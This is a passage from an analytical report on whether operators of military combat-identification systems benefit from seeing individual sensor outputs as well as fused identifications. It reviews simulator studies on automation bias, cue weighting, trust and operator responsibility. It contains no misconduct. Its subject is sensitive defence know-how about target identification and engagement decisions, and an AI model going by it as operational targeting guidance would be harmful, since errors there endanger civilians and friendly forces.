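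One panel listed the evidence for and against the system's assessment, and the assumptions a commander would have to accept. For example, to treat an aircraft as a threat, the commander might have to assume that it carried a weapon. The commander could send a friendly aircraft to check. The designers hoped the list would counter the tendency to settle on an early explanation and overlook contrary evidence.

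Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, tested a version of the display in a simulator with eight expert teams. Each team ran two crowded, ambiguous scenarios with its usual equipment and two with the new display added. With the display, teams sent fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

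These results support giving commanders a better-organized picture, but they provide little evidence about sensor outputs in particular. The display also plotted each aircraft's past movements and reminded officers which actions were due, and Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to measure each panel's contribution. An earlier analysis of how such officers assess a situation suggests that lists of evidence would help in a minority of cases. Officers matched what they saw to something familiar in 87 per cent of the relevant exchanges of information. In only 12 per cent did they build an explanation from the evidence, the process the list was meant to support.

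Another panel came closer to showing each sensor's readings separately. It marked each of eight parameters as fitting a typical threat, not fitting it, or unknown. Officers could move the cursor over a parameter to read the details, such as the type of radar detected and the aircraft and missile associated with it. Hutchins and colleagues considered this an advantage because officers didn't have to talk to the electronic warfare operator to get those details. But Morrison and colleagues report that officers did not much like the panel or use it as intended, and the designers dropped it from the next version.

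### What context adds

*Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (George, Banerjee and Moore, 2018) gives a simple example of knowledge that a sensor lacks. A sensor reports Russian bombers with 80 per cent confidence, once over Kiev and once over New York. An operator could accept both reports and so report an 80 per cent chance of bombers over New York. The operator could reject whatever seems implausible, but then there is little point in having the sensor. Or the operator could correct the figures, for example to 90 per cent over Kiev and 0.01 per cent over New York.

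Bayes' rule gives the prior probability that each correction implies. Suppose the sensor's 80 per cent assumes even odds beforehand, so its evidence favours bombers by four to one. An operator who ends up at 90 per cent for Kiev must have put the chance of bombers there at about 69 per cent before the report. For New York, the prior chance must have been about 1 in 40,000.

Subjective logic includes prior knowledge as a base rate, but gives it no more weight than two observations. In the earlier example of 18 observations for "hostile" and 6 against, the fused opinion gave a probability of 73 per cent with a base rate of one half. Lowering the base rate to 1 in 40,000 reduces the probability only to 69 per cent. If a display relies on these opinions, the pilot must therefore do most of the work of adjusting for the base rate.

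George and colleagues instead conclude from their example that software should make the correction. Their method learns which objects tend to appear together in a given setting and adjusts uncertain readings to match. In an invented missile-defence scenario, a camera identifies one warhead, but its image of a second is too blurred to classify, and the second could equally be any of three types. The probability of one type rises from 33 to 67 per cent if the launching country often fires it with the identified type, and drops to 16 per cent if the country rarely uses it.

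They also applied the method to a public collection of more than 82,000 labelled photographs. A blurred object next to a dog might have been another dog, a cat or a pair of skis, and the invented sensor reading gave a 33 per cent chance that it was skis. The method reduced this to under 1 per cent for animal photographs and raised it to 64 per cent for sports photographs.

The software can therefore use context too, if someone has defined it in advance and supplied the right data. George and colleagues considered only which objects appear together, and they designed the model so that context would not override a highly confident sensor. The model also needs the setting as an input or has to estimate it. In one trial the image contained six warheads of two types, and the launching country was unknown. George and colleagues remark that a clever human would suspect the country that rarely uses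 the third type. A person who acted on that suspicion would have lowered the probability that the blurred warhead was of the third type. The model raised it slightly, from 33 to 37 per cent, because it gave that country a 49 per cent probability and split the rest between two countries that often use the third type.

The bomber example also weakens the argument for showing sensor outputs, because an operator can reject a report of bombers over New York using only the fused result and the location. But the fused result gives no ground for doubting one sensor more than another, so operators need the sensor outputs when they know something about a particular sensor. For example, a pilot may have heard at the morning briefing that an allied squadron's transponders were failing. To use that information, the pilot has to know whether the identification depended on a missing IFF reply.

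Letting operators overrule the system improves identification only if they do it selectively. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 identifications right, and an operator rejects half of the 100 wrong ones. The total improves only if the operator also rejects fewer than 50 of the 900 right ones, or about 1 in 18. If the system gets 990 right, the limit drops to fewer than 5 in 990, or about 1 in 200. Operators therefore have to be more selective as the fused result becomes more accurate. This calculation treats all errors as equal. A commander who fears shooting down an airliner more than letting an enemy through would accept more rejections of correct identifications.

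### Decisions at machine speed

Couch and Miller concede that a person who takes minutes to reach a decision cannot take full part in any single decision that software completes in a fraction of a second. Under their strict definition, a person in the loop takes part in every phase, works in parallel with the software, and may compare their own conclusion with the software's. A person on the loop can respond faster but may have seen only some of the inputs.

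They respond by dividing the work into levels. The pilot supervises the sensors, the fusion and the recommended identification ("on the loop") and makes the final identification ("in the loop"). This lets the software process data at its own speed while leaving the most important decision to the pilot.

This division does not fit well with their own definition. A pilot who only supervises the sensors and the fusion has handed over much of the observing and orienting, and the institute's earlier thesis found that orienting mattered most. To be in the loop for the final identification, the pilot would have to catch up on that work from the display. The display shows each sensor's opinion to make this possible, but reading the opinions takes time that the pilot may not have.

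The time an operator has depends more on the target than on the software. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported on a US Air Force experiment in which two companies' planning tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, or about one every 0.6 seconds. No one could review them all at that rate, but they addressed only about 20 problems, so a person choosing one solution for each would have had three minutes per choice. In air defence, an aircraft 50 kilometres away and approaching at 250 metres a second takes 200 seconds to arrive, enough time to look at three sensor results and perhaps query the aircraft again. If the aircraft is one of forty tracks, or the target is a missile flying several times as fast, the operator may have only a few seconds.

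Operators may not use even the time they have. *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, from the US defence information centre DSIAC, describes how excessive trust made the Patriot air-defence system in effect fully autonomous, even though it had a person in the loop, and led to friendly-fire deaths. It lists poor understanding of the system, inadequate training and too little time to deliberate among the causes of such accidents in air defence. More sensor detail might help operators understand the system, but it could not make up for inadequate training unless they were taught how to read it, and it would probably leave them less time to deliberate.

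In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), a US Army War College essay, Pfaff adds that a reliable system can be harder to supervise. Pfaff cites Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention, while systems that fail more often keep their supervisors alert. If this is right, the operator of a very good fusion system will seldom look at the sensor outputs and may miss them on the rare occasion when they matter.

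Pfaff is less worried about software that classifies vehicles than about software that predicts an enemy's plans, because people can in principle verify a classification and retrain the software if it was wrong. But retraining helps only in later engagements. An operator who has to approve the current one needs to check the classification before the weapon is fired, and the sensor outputs may be the only way to do so.

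### Blame without control

Suppose a system wrongly identifies an airliner as hostile although one of its sensors indicates a civilian aircraft. The operator has eight seconds to decide and approves the engagement, and the airliner is shot down. If the display showed only the fused result, investigators would ask why the designers hid the disagreement between sensors. If it showed every sensor, they would instead ask why the operator ignored the warning, even though the operator may have had no better chance of preventing the mistake.

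*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute for Asia-Pacific security studies, treats detailed records as an advantage. It argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, whereas software can record what information was considered and which options were rejected, providing evidence to hold a commander to account. But a record of what the display showed does not establish what the operator had time to take in. The system can also store the sensor outputs for an inquiry without displaying them, so the need for an audit trail does not justify a fuller display.

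Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four conditions for effective oversight: epistemic access (an adequate understanding of the situation), causal power to change the outcome, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Sensor outputs can improve the overseer's understanding, but they add no causal power. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes an overseer's capability from the feasibility of intervening. Even a skilled, well-informed operator with full authority may find that intervening takes too much effort or that it is too late to intervene.

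In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how a lack of choice affects an overseer's sense of responsibility. They had 274 people, recruited online, monitor an autonomous delivery drone in ten short videos. In each video the drone encountered a problem, such as bad weather, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. The screen listed six actions. One group could choose any of them. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out the options it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash.

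Participants with only one action felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups did, even though everyone had the same video and status readings. They also felt they knew less and had contributed less to the outcome. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions. Accuracy improved significantly only in the group with one action, where the AI had in effect already decided.

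In this experiment, the same information did not produce the same sense of responsibility when people had no real choice. Participants with only one available action could reject it, but they did so in only about 3 per cent of decisions, probably because, as Faas and colleagues suggest, rejecting it could not save the drone. They call this a pseudo-choice and warn that designers may be tempted to offer such choices to make oversight look meaningful. The participants were novices in a simulation, and the study measured how responsible they felt, which may differ from how much others would blame them.

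Evidence is mixed on whether showing more detail leads others to blame the operator. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a study of reactions to harm caused by algorithms, found that an AI system's explanation of its decision did not in itself change how much people blamed anyone involved. This suggests that added detail does not always shift blame to the operator. But explanations that revealed discrimination increased blame on both the developer and the user. A sensor output that disagrees with the fused result may also increase blame, since it too reveals a reason to stop.

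*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) raises a related concern that developers could use explanations to give people affected by automated decisions a false sense of understanding and control. A display of each sensor's result could mislead an operator or a court in the same way if nobody could act on it in time.

Whether an operator's approval is a pseudo-choice depends on what the operator can do instead. If a fighter can still fly out to look at the aircraft, holding fire is a real alternative, and a visible conflict between sensors gives the operator a reason to choose it. But when a suspected missile is ten seconds from the ship, holding fire may mean being hit, and the display mainly records a doubt the operator had no way to resolve.

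## How well people combine separate sensor readings

An operator who sees several sensor outputs has to weigh them, and may arrive at a different identification from the fused result. Whether this improves the decision depends on how well people combine readings. Psychologists have tested this ability with images, gauges and classifiers, usually by comparing people's performance with a mathematical ideal. People can come close to the ideal when all the sources are equally good, but when quality varies they often give a poor source too much weight, and can then do worse than if they had never seen it.

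### What two sensors should achieve together

Foyle's *Sensor Fusion Display Evaluation Using Information Integration Models in Enhanced/Synthetic Vision Applications*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, provides a useful benchmark from civil aviation. It considers cockpit displays that merge images from several sensors so that pilots can see traffic on a runway in fog. Suppose that each of two sensors alone gives a pilot a 0.70 probability of detecting a vehicle on the runway, and that the merged image raises this to 0.80. A designer needs a benchmark to judge whether that improvement is large or whether to expect more.

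Foyle answers with two models from research on perception. In the simpler one, the pilot makes a separate decision about each image and reports a vehicle if either image shows one:

p₁₂ = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂

The pilot then misses the vehicle only if both images fail, which happens with probability 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, so the two sensors together should allow a detection rate of 0.91. An observed rate of 0.80 is 0.10 better than one sensor alone, which is less than half of the possible gain of 0.21.

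False alarms combine in the same way. If each image alone causes a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, a pilot who responds to either image will raise one 19 per cent of the time. Foyle therefore corrects all the probabilities for lucky guesses before applying the formula.

The other model assumes that the pilot keeps the strength of each impression, so that two faint signs can add up to a convincing one. It uses sensitivity (d′), which measures how well an observer tells targets from non-targets:

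d′₁₂ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

A d′ of zero means performance is at chance. If half of all trials contain a target and the observer has no bias towards either answer, a d′ of 1 means about 69 per cent correct. Two sensors with a d′ of 1 each should give a combined d′ of 1.41, or 76 per cent correct.

Both models assume that the sensors provide independent information. If the same fog hides the same vehicles from both sensors, the second adds nothing and detection stays at 0.70. The shortfall in Foyle's example could therefore come from the sensors, the fusion software or the pilot.

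### Gains and losses compared with one sensor

Foyle interprets such results by comparing performance with both sensors to performance with each sensor alone. The paper gives four invented cases in which the pilot reaches 0.72 with both sensors. The predictions in the table come from the first formula.

| Case | Sensor 1 alone | Sensor 2 alone | Predicted together | Reached together | Foyle's term |
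|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.72 | Performance decrement |
| B | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.72 | Performance enhancement, below the prediction |
| C | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.72 | Performance enhancement, at the prediction |
| D | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.72 | Performance super-enhancement |

In case A, the pilot would do better to switch off the first sensor. Either the software has removed something useful from the picture, or the pilot cannot cope with both sources.

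Foyle illustrates Case D with a random-dot stereogram, a pair of images that each look like meaningless dots. A viewer who sees one with each eye perceives a shape in depth that neither image contains. Some information exists only in the relation between two sensors, and an operator who reads their outputs separately might never find it. This is an argument for early fusion, which a display of separate sensor outputs cannot replace.

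Foyle also recommends a control condition in which pilots do the same task with both original images, on two screens or a split screen. Pilots should do better with fusion software than in this condition, because otherwise they combine the images just as well without it. If they do badly with the merged image but well with the split screen, the fault is probably in the software.

### A poor image beside a good one

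Foyle had already run the two-screen condition in a 1992 experiment. Four people looked for a target on two displays, and Foyle found combinations of image quality at which they reached 0.72 with both. In ten of the 18 resulting data points, people did better with both displays than with the better one alone.

One participant came close to the ideal. The two displays alone gave this person 0.60 and 0.36, which predicts 0.74 together.

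People benefited from the second display when the first was of moderate quality, with a detection probability of about 0.50 on its own. When the first was poor, at about 0.30, people reached 0.72 with both displays only if the second gave 0.80 or 0.90 on its own. According to the formula, a second display that gave 0.60 should have been enough. These participants would have detected more targets if they had ignored the poor image. The two displays carried independent information, so overlap between the sensors cannot explain the loss.

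Foyle's explanation is that people gave both displays equal weight whatever their quality. Jones (2016), in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, provides a formula that shows what this costs. If an observer gives two independent sources the weights w₁ and w₂, then

d′₁₂ = (w₁d′₁ + w₂d′₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)

The best weights are proportional to each source's d′ and give Foyle's second model. Equal weights give a combined d′ of (d′₁ + d′₂)/√2. A poor source then adds as much random variation as a good one, but much less information. The next table applies the formula to a good sensor with a d′ of 2, which alone gives 84 per cent correct.

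| d′ of the second sensor | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 86% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 85% |
| 0 | 76% | 84% |

Weighting two sensors equally does almost no harm when one is half as good as the other. It becomes worse than ignoring the weaker sensor once that sensor's d′ falls below about 41 per cent of the stronger one's. An operator who ignores a sensor a quarter as good as the other does only one percentage point worse than with perfect weighting.

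The experiment had only four participants, and their detection scores don't prove that they used equal weights. Jones warns that different strategies can produce nearly the same sensitivity. People who divided a limited viewing time evenly between the screens might have produced a similar pattern. To settle this, an experimenter has to measure how much each source influences the answers.

### Displays with three to sixteen gauges

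In the 1980s, the psychologist Robert Sorkin and several students measured how well people combine separate readings. The best evidence in favour of human fusion comes from *A Detection Theory Analysis of Visual Display Performance* (Mabry, 1987), a thesis that Sorkin supervised at Purdue University.

Participants saw up to 16 gauges or two-digit numbers at once. On each trial, a computer drew all the readings from one of two overlapping distributions, "noise" with a mean of 1.6 or "signal" with a mean of 2.4, and participants had to say which one. A single reading allowed a d′ of about 0.9, or 67 per cent correct. An ideal observer's d′ grows with the square root of the number of readings, so it would be correct 91 per cent of the time with nine readings and 96 per cent with sixteen.

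In an earlier experiment that Mabry describes, Sorkin and Weldon showed people such displays for about a second. People performed close to the ideal with every type of display, but fell further behind it with nine or sixteen elements, especially when the elements were numbers. Mabry tested eight more people with shorter exposures. With a row of gauges, they kept improving as the number of gauges rose to 16, even when they had only 117 milliseconds to look. With numbers shown for 233 milliseconds, they stopped improving at about two numbers.

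Mabry then estimated each position's weight from how strongly its reading affected the answers. In a row of nine numbers, only the three in the centre had much influence. In a square of nine numbers, mostly just one position did. With gauges, many positions contributed.

Operators usually have longer than a quarter of a second, but someone monitoring forty tracks may only glance at each. These results suggest that in a glance they would take in a few numbers and miss the rest. A table of beliefs and uncertainties for each sensor, as in Couch and Miller's cockpit proposal, would be hard to read that quickly.

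Every reading in Mabry's experiments was equally informative, so equal weighting was the correct strategy. In *Detection of visual signals consisting of multiple information sources*, another dissertation under Sorkin, Elvers used displays of three, six, nine or fifteen gauges, some of which separated signal from noise better than others. Elvers expected people to weight each gauge by its quality, but they did so only with three gauges, and much less strongly than the ideal. With six or more, they weighted all the gauges equally.

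Sorkin also covered this work in *Auditory Pattern Memory*, a 1989 report to the US Air Force, and concluded that it was "very difficult" for observers to use the best weights when sources differ in quality. Elvers's evidence is more direct than Foyle's because Elvers measured the weights instead of inferring them from the number of targets people detected.

Combat identification requires operators to identify targets as well as detect them. Another of Elvers's experiments suggests that the findings about detection also apply to identification. People had to say which of three gauge patterns had appeared, if any, and how well they detected single patterns predicted how well they did.

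A combat system may have only three or four sensors on a target, and Elvers found that people still weighted readings by quality to some extent with that many. Operators may also know their sensors better than students know a row of identical gauges. A pilot who has flown for years with an IFF receiver has seen it fail. But the pilot has to remember the sensors' weaknesses while flying, and a sensor's quality changes with range, weather and the angle of the target.

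### When each source gives a verdict

Gauges and images resemble a sensor's raw data. Recent experiments with AI classifiers come closer to the separate classifications used in decision fusion.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people verdicts from one, three or five classifiers. The 260 participants in this part of the study each made 50 yes-or-no predictions on one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want a second meeting. They first answered on their own, averaging 64 per cent accuracy, then read the verdicts with short explanations and answered again. Every classifier was a decision tree with exactly 70 per cent accuracy on the test cases.

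In two of the three tasks, people were more accurate with three classifiers than with one. On income, average accuracy was 73.7 per cent with three and 70.6 per cent with one. On dating, median accuracy was 68 per cent with three and 64 per cent with one. The difference on reoffending was not significant. Five classifiers were not significantly better than one in any task.

If the classifiers had made independent errors, a simple majority vote would have been right 78 per cent of the time with three classifiers and 84 per cent with five. These classification trees were trained on the same 500 cases and probably shared many errors, so their actual majority vote would have been less accurate. The gap in accuracy between people and a majority vote is therefore smaller than these figures suggest.

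Participants treated disagreement among the classifiers as a warning. In the income task, those who first answered correctly and then saw a wrong majority kept their answer 60 per cent of the time when one of the three classifiers dissented, but only 21 per cent when all three opposed them. Dissent also made participants less likely to take good advice. When they were wrong and the majority was right, they switched 46 per cent of the time if one classifier dissented, compared with 90 per cent if all three agreed.

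This means that a visible dissenting sensor on a fused display would save some correct judgements and spoil others. When participants had first disagreed with the majority, their final judgements about income were slightly more accurate after unanimous verdicts (57 per cent) than after non-unanimous ones (51 per cent).

With five classifiers, people improved after a 4–1 split but not after a 3–2 split. If the classifiers are independent and of equal quality, a 3–2 split provides as much evidence as a 2–1 split, because the majority leads by one vote in both. Yet participants improved after 2–1 splits in all three tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the difference to confusion from too many conflicting opinions. The cases with a 3–2 split may also have been harder, with a less reliable majority.

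Because the classifiers were equally accurate, the experiment could not test whether people recognize the better ones. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 89 people made perceptual judgements with seven artificial advisers, which differed in accuracy and in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. Participants relied more on good advisers than on bad ones, but the difference was smaller than it should have been according to a Bayesian calculation.

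*AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), the University of Milano-Bicocca's account of this study, reports that the gap was particularly large with the best advisers. It persisted when participants were told how accurate they and the adviser were. This is discouraging for a display that shows a reliability figure for each sensor and leaves the operator to weight the readings. However, the researchers attribute the gap partly to people favouring their own opinions. An operator comparing a radar with a camera has no stake in either, so that part of the problem may not arise.

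*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) studied numerical forecasts made with AI advice. When people saw recommendations from two AI systems at once, their final forecasts fitted weights of close to a third each: 0.37 and 0.28 on the two systems and 0.35 on their own first forecast. Equal weights are sensible if the three forecasts are about equally accurate, so the figures show how people tend to combine forecasts, not that they combine them badly.

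### Fused and separate images in a flight simulator

In *Cognitively-Engineered Multisensor Data Fusion Systems for Military Applications*, Muller (2006) tested officers in a simulated attack. Half saw fused images, and the rest saw separate images.

Muller asked nine people to think aloud while they interpreted visible and infrared images. When they were calm, all of them noticed small details. When they had other tasks to do and the images disappeared after a short time, all nine missed such details. Eight also missed the kinds of connections between objects and their surroundings that they had made before, and six overlooked man-made objects completely. The two conditions used different pictures, so stress may not explain all of the difference. But the results suggest that people who combine images well at a desk may not do so in a cockpit.

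For the main experiment, Muller wrote software that sorted the infrared image into four levels of brightness, coloured them and laid the result over the visible image. Twelve active-duty officers then flew a mission in a fighter simulator with a wide dome display, trying to find a terrorist leader's convoy while evading aircraft and missiles. Warm vehicles counted as hostile and cold ones as neutral. At each of four points on the route, images of one vehicle appeared for 30 seconds, and the officer had to classify it and name its type.

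The dissertation's summary calls the participants fighter pilots, but the requirement was 30 hours in a military aircraft or simulator.

Muller compared the groups on time, accuracy and confidence for each vehicle:

- Officers with fused images found the hostile vehicle in the wide view faster, though they identified it no more accurately.
- In one medium view, the fused group identified a warm vehicle more accurately.
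- In the other medium view, which showed a cold vehicle, everyone was correct but the fused group took longer. Half of the officers who used fused images said the background had distracted them.
- For a large, obvious vehicle in the narrow view, the group with separate images was more confident.

Over all four vehicles, there was no significant difference in time, accuracy or confidence.

The differences for individual vehicles are weak evidence. Muller counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than one time in ten, so about one of the twelve vehicle comparisons should pass by chance. Four passed, two in favour of each method. The lack of an overall difference isn't strong evidence either, because with six people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, roughly one and a half standard deviations.

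The display also put the separate images at a disadvantage because the screen had room for only one at a time. The officers had to press a button to move between the visible image and two infrared ones, and remember what they had just seen. Foyle's control condition would have shown the images side by side. Muller did not measure performance with each sensor alone, so the results cannot show whether either group benefited from having more than one sensor.

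All six officers who used the fused images said such a system would make their job easier, but their overall results did not differ significantly from the other group's. Operators' approval is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their decisions.

### What this means for a display with both levels

The software should do the routine weighting so that operators don't have to. In the earlier cockpit example, the three sensors' beliefs in "enemy" were 0.80, 0.80 and 0.10, and the fused result was 0.75. A pilot who weighted the three equally would get 0.57. If the rules of engagement required 0.70, that pilot would hold fire even though the fused identification met the standard.

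Operators would do even worse if they overruled the fused result whenever any sensor differed from it. If the only choices are "hostile" and "not hostile", an operator who reverses the fused result whenever one particular sensor differs from it always ends up with that sensor's answer. If the fused result is right 90 per cent of the time and the sensor 70 per cent, the operator's accuracy falls to 70 per cent.

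Disagreement between sensors is more useful as a reason to get more evidence. A display could also limit how many sensor outputs it shows at first. Elvers found that people weighted sources by quality to some extent when they had three, but not when they had six, and Tsuchiya and Baba found that five verdicts brought no clear benefit over one. Neither result establishes three as a limit for trained crews.

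Another possibility, examined in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), is for a person and an AI system to each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In every dataset compared, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, because people were poor at telling right advice from wrong.

Suppose people are right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent, with independent errors. The procedure is right in about 83 per cent of cases and needs the second person in 38 per cent. To match that accuracy, one person advised by the AI would have to, for instance, accept 70 per cent of its valid corrections and reject 70 per cent of its wrong ones. In air defence, one operator could judge the sensor outputs before seeing the fused result, but another operator may not be available in the seconds that remain.

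These experiments are much better evidence of how well people can replace fusion than of how well they can check it. Participants in the gauge and classifier experiments had no computed combination to compare with the separate readings. The experiments also left out the situations in which sensor outputs should be most valuable, such as when a sensor has failed or been deceived.

In those situations the software's weights may be wrong as well. Suppose the software combines a sensor with a d′ of 2 and another with a d′ of 1, using the best weights, and is right 87 per cent of the time. If an enemy jams the better sensor so that it produces only noise, and the software doesn't detect this, accuracy drops to 59 per cent. An operator who gave both sensors equal weight would be right 64 per cent of the time, but would need to know which sensor had failed, and ignore it, to reach 69 per cent.

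## How operators respond to a fused score or a recommendation

Operators who receive a fused result don't have to combine the sensor readings themselves, but they must decide when to believe the result. In simulator experiments, people follow wrong results and reject correct ones. A confidence figure can change how readily they follow the system, and evidence such as a camera image can help them catch individual errors. None of the experiments below tested whether operators make better decisions when they see each sensor's output as well as the fused result.

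### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Operators who follow a system without checking it, a tendency called automation bias, can fire on an aircraft the system wrongly labels hostile or overlook a real threat it hasn't reported. Experience may not protect against this. Waldron, Patrick and colleagues (2008), in *Designing information fusion for the encoding of visual-spatial information*, cite earlier work in which experienced pilots were as susceptible as students.

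Operators can also make the opposite error and ignore good advice, often after too many false alarms (the cry-wolf effect). Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (getting on with other work while it is silent). False alarms weaken compliance and missed events weaken reliance, so an operator can distrust a system's alarms and still rely on it to catch events.

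Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots perform a tracking task that stood in for flying while they watched a traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. An automatic alert that was right about 75 per cent of the time helped them. Pilots complied with the alert less in an experiment with four false alarms for every miss than in one where false alarms and misses were equally common. Yet they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the tracking task. They could see the traffic for themselves, so they could check an alert they doubted.

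False alarms become a bigger problem when real targets are rare. In the second experiment, the alert caught 42 of 46 conflicts and gave 16 false alarms for the other 34 aircraft, so 42 of its 58 alarms were correct. If only one aircraft in 100 were hostile, about one in 52 alarms from a combat identification system with the same hit and false-alarm rates would be correct.

An operator who sees only the system's label for a track, and knows nothing else about the situation, cannot tell a wrong label from a right one. Suppose a system labels tracks "hostile" or "not hostile" and is right 80 per cent of the time. An operator who accepts a random 80 per cent of its labels and reverses the rest will be right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of cases, compared with 80 per cent for one who accepts every label. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the best policy is therefore to accept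 every label, including the wrong ones.

People don't consistently follow a reliable aid and ignore an unreliable one. In earlier research that Wickens and Colcombe review, people with a highly reliable aid did better than they did alone, but worse than if they had always followed it. When reliability fell below about 75 per cent, some kept relying on the aid even though they would have done better to ignore it.

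### A fused score with the sensor data one step away

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) tested how people respond to fused scores that are sometimes misleading. They put 28 people in an F-16 simulator to attack enemy air defences with the help of four uncrewed aircraft. Half were military pilots averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and the others had little or no flying experience.

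Each person flew four missions of up to 15 minutes, each with five tracks to classify as real targets or decoys. A tablet in the cockpit showed a score from 0 to 100 per cent for each track, which combined sensor data from the uncrewed aircraft. A score above 80 per cent meant high confidence that the track was a real target, and under the rules of engagement participants were to treat it as a recommendation to attack. Participants could also drill down, opening the sensor outputs behind a fused result to see the data from each uncrewed aircraft. After each decision, they saw a message showing whether they had been right.

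The experimenters controlled which scores were accurate. In two missions they also added a second task, in which some fishing boats turned hostile and the participant had to steer clear of them.

| Mission | Fused scores for the five tracks | Hostile boats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three misleading, then two accurate | Yes |
| 2 | All accurate | Yes |
| 3 | Three accurate, then two misleading | No |
| 4 | All misleading | No |

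The table follows the paper's results section. The methods section gives different schedules for missions 3 and 4, with all five scores misleading in mission 3. The methods section is probably wrong, because participants trusted the system about as much in mission 3 as in mission 2.

During each mission, participants used the tablet to rate their trust from 1 to 5. The average was 3.82 for missions 2 and 3, in which most or all scores were accurate, and 2.37 for missions 1 and 4. These averages give more weight to ratings made soon after a participant learned whether a decision had been right.

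In missions 2 and 3, participants also followed the recommendations more often and classified more tracks correctly. The difference between missions accounted for about 58 per cent of the variation in compliance and 54 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The published statistics suggest that the analyses covered only 76 to 88 of the 112 missions and treated each person's missions as if different people had flown them. The differences are so large that they would probably still appear in a stricter analysis.

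Participants followed misleading scores less often, but their accuracy also fell, so the lower compliance is not clear evidence of healthy scepticism. In mission 4, a participant who did the opposite of every recommendation would have classified all five tracks correctly. One who guessed would have followed about half the recommendations and been right about half the time. Participants may therefore have stopped believing the scores but been unable to work out which tracks were real. Alternatively, some may have checked the sensor data successfully while others followed the scores.

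The drop in trust is harder to interpret because participants could learn from the messages after each decision that the scores were misleading, without opening the sensor data. In combat, confirmation may come late or not at all, so an operator might trust a misleading system longer than these participants did.

Scielzo and Lin conclude that the first few scores in a mission set a participant's trust for the rest of it, and that trust reset in the next mission. If so, an operator who has just seen three correct identifications is poorly prepared for a fourth that is wrong. But their analysis compares whole missions, and three of the five scores came before the change, so the mission average would reflect those early scores even if trust adjusted quickly afterwards. Comparing ratings just before and just after the change would be a better test.

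Trust ratings made during missions did not correlate significantly with accuracy or compliance, but ratings from a questionnaire completed after each mission did, at 0.41 for accuracy and 0.48 for compliance. This does not show that trust made people more accurate, since accurate scores from the system would have raised both trust and accuracy.

The extra task had little measurable effect, and Scielzo and Lin suggest that it may not have been demanding enough. In mission 1, participants who reported a higher workload followed fewer recommendations and classified fewer tracks correctly. The other missions showed no such relationship.

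Pilots scored higher than novices on a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust technology (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5). They were also about 17 years older on average, so flying experience may not explain the difference. The paper does not compare the two groups' accuracy.

The experiment cannot show whether access to the sensor data helped, because every participant had it in every mission. The paper also doesn't report how often participants opened the data, although it lists interactions with the tablet among its measures. Participants may have ignored the sensor data, run out of time to open it (the time needed depends partly on the layout), or looked at it and misread it.

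The paper also doesn't report what the individual readings showed when a fused score was misleading. If one aircraft's sensors contradicted the score, a careful participant could have caught the error. If the readings from all four aircraft supported it, checking the arithmetic would have made the misleading score more convincing. A follow-up experiment would need a group with no drill-down, a record of each time the other participants used it, and errors of both kinds.

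### Status information and recommendations

Earlier experiments compared status information about a situation with recommendations on what to do about it.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested a status display and a command display, which gave recommendations, with 27 pilots who flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots used each display and nine had no aid. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, particularly with the command display and when the icing conditions were unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

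In *Status or Recommendation*, Crocoll and Coury (1990) tested a decision aid that gave people status information, a recommendation or both in a simulated air-defence task. The aid's errors did more harm when it recommended a decision than when it only provided status information.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 people chose which friendly units should fire at which enemy targets. A computer either organized the information for them or recommended choices. When the computer was right 80 per cent of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more if it recommended choices than if it organized information. When it was right only 60 per cent of the time, its errors reduced accuracy with both kinds of help. The difference at 80 per cent probably arose because people had more reason to stop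 checking the more reliable system.

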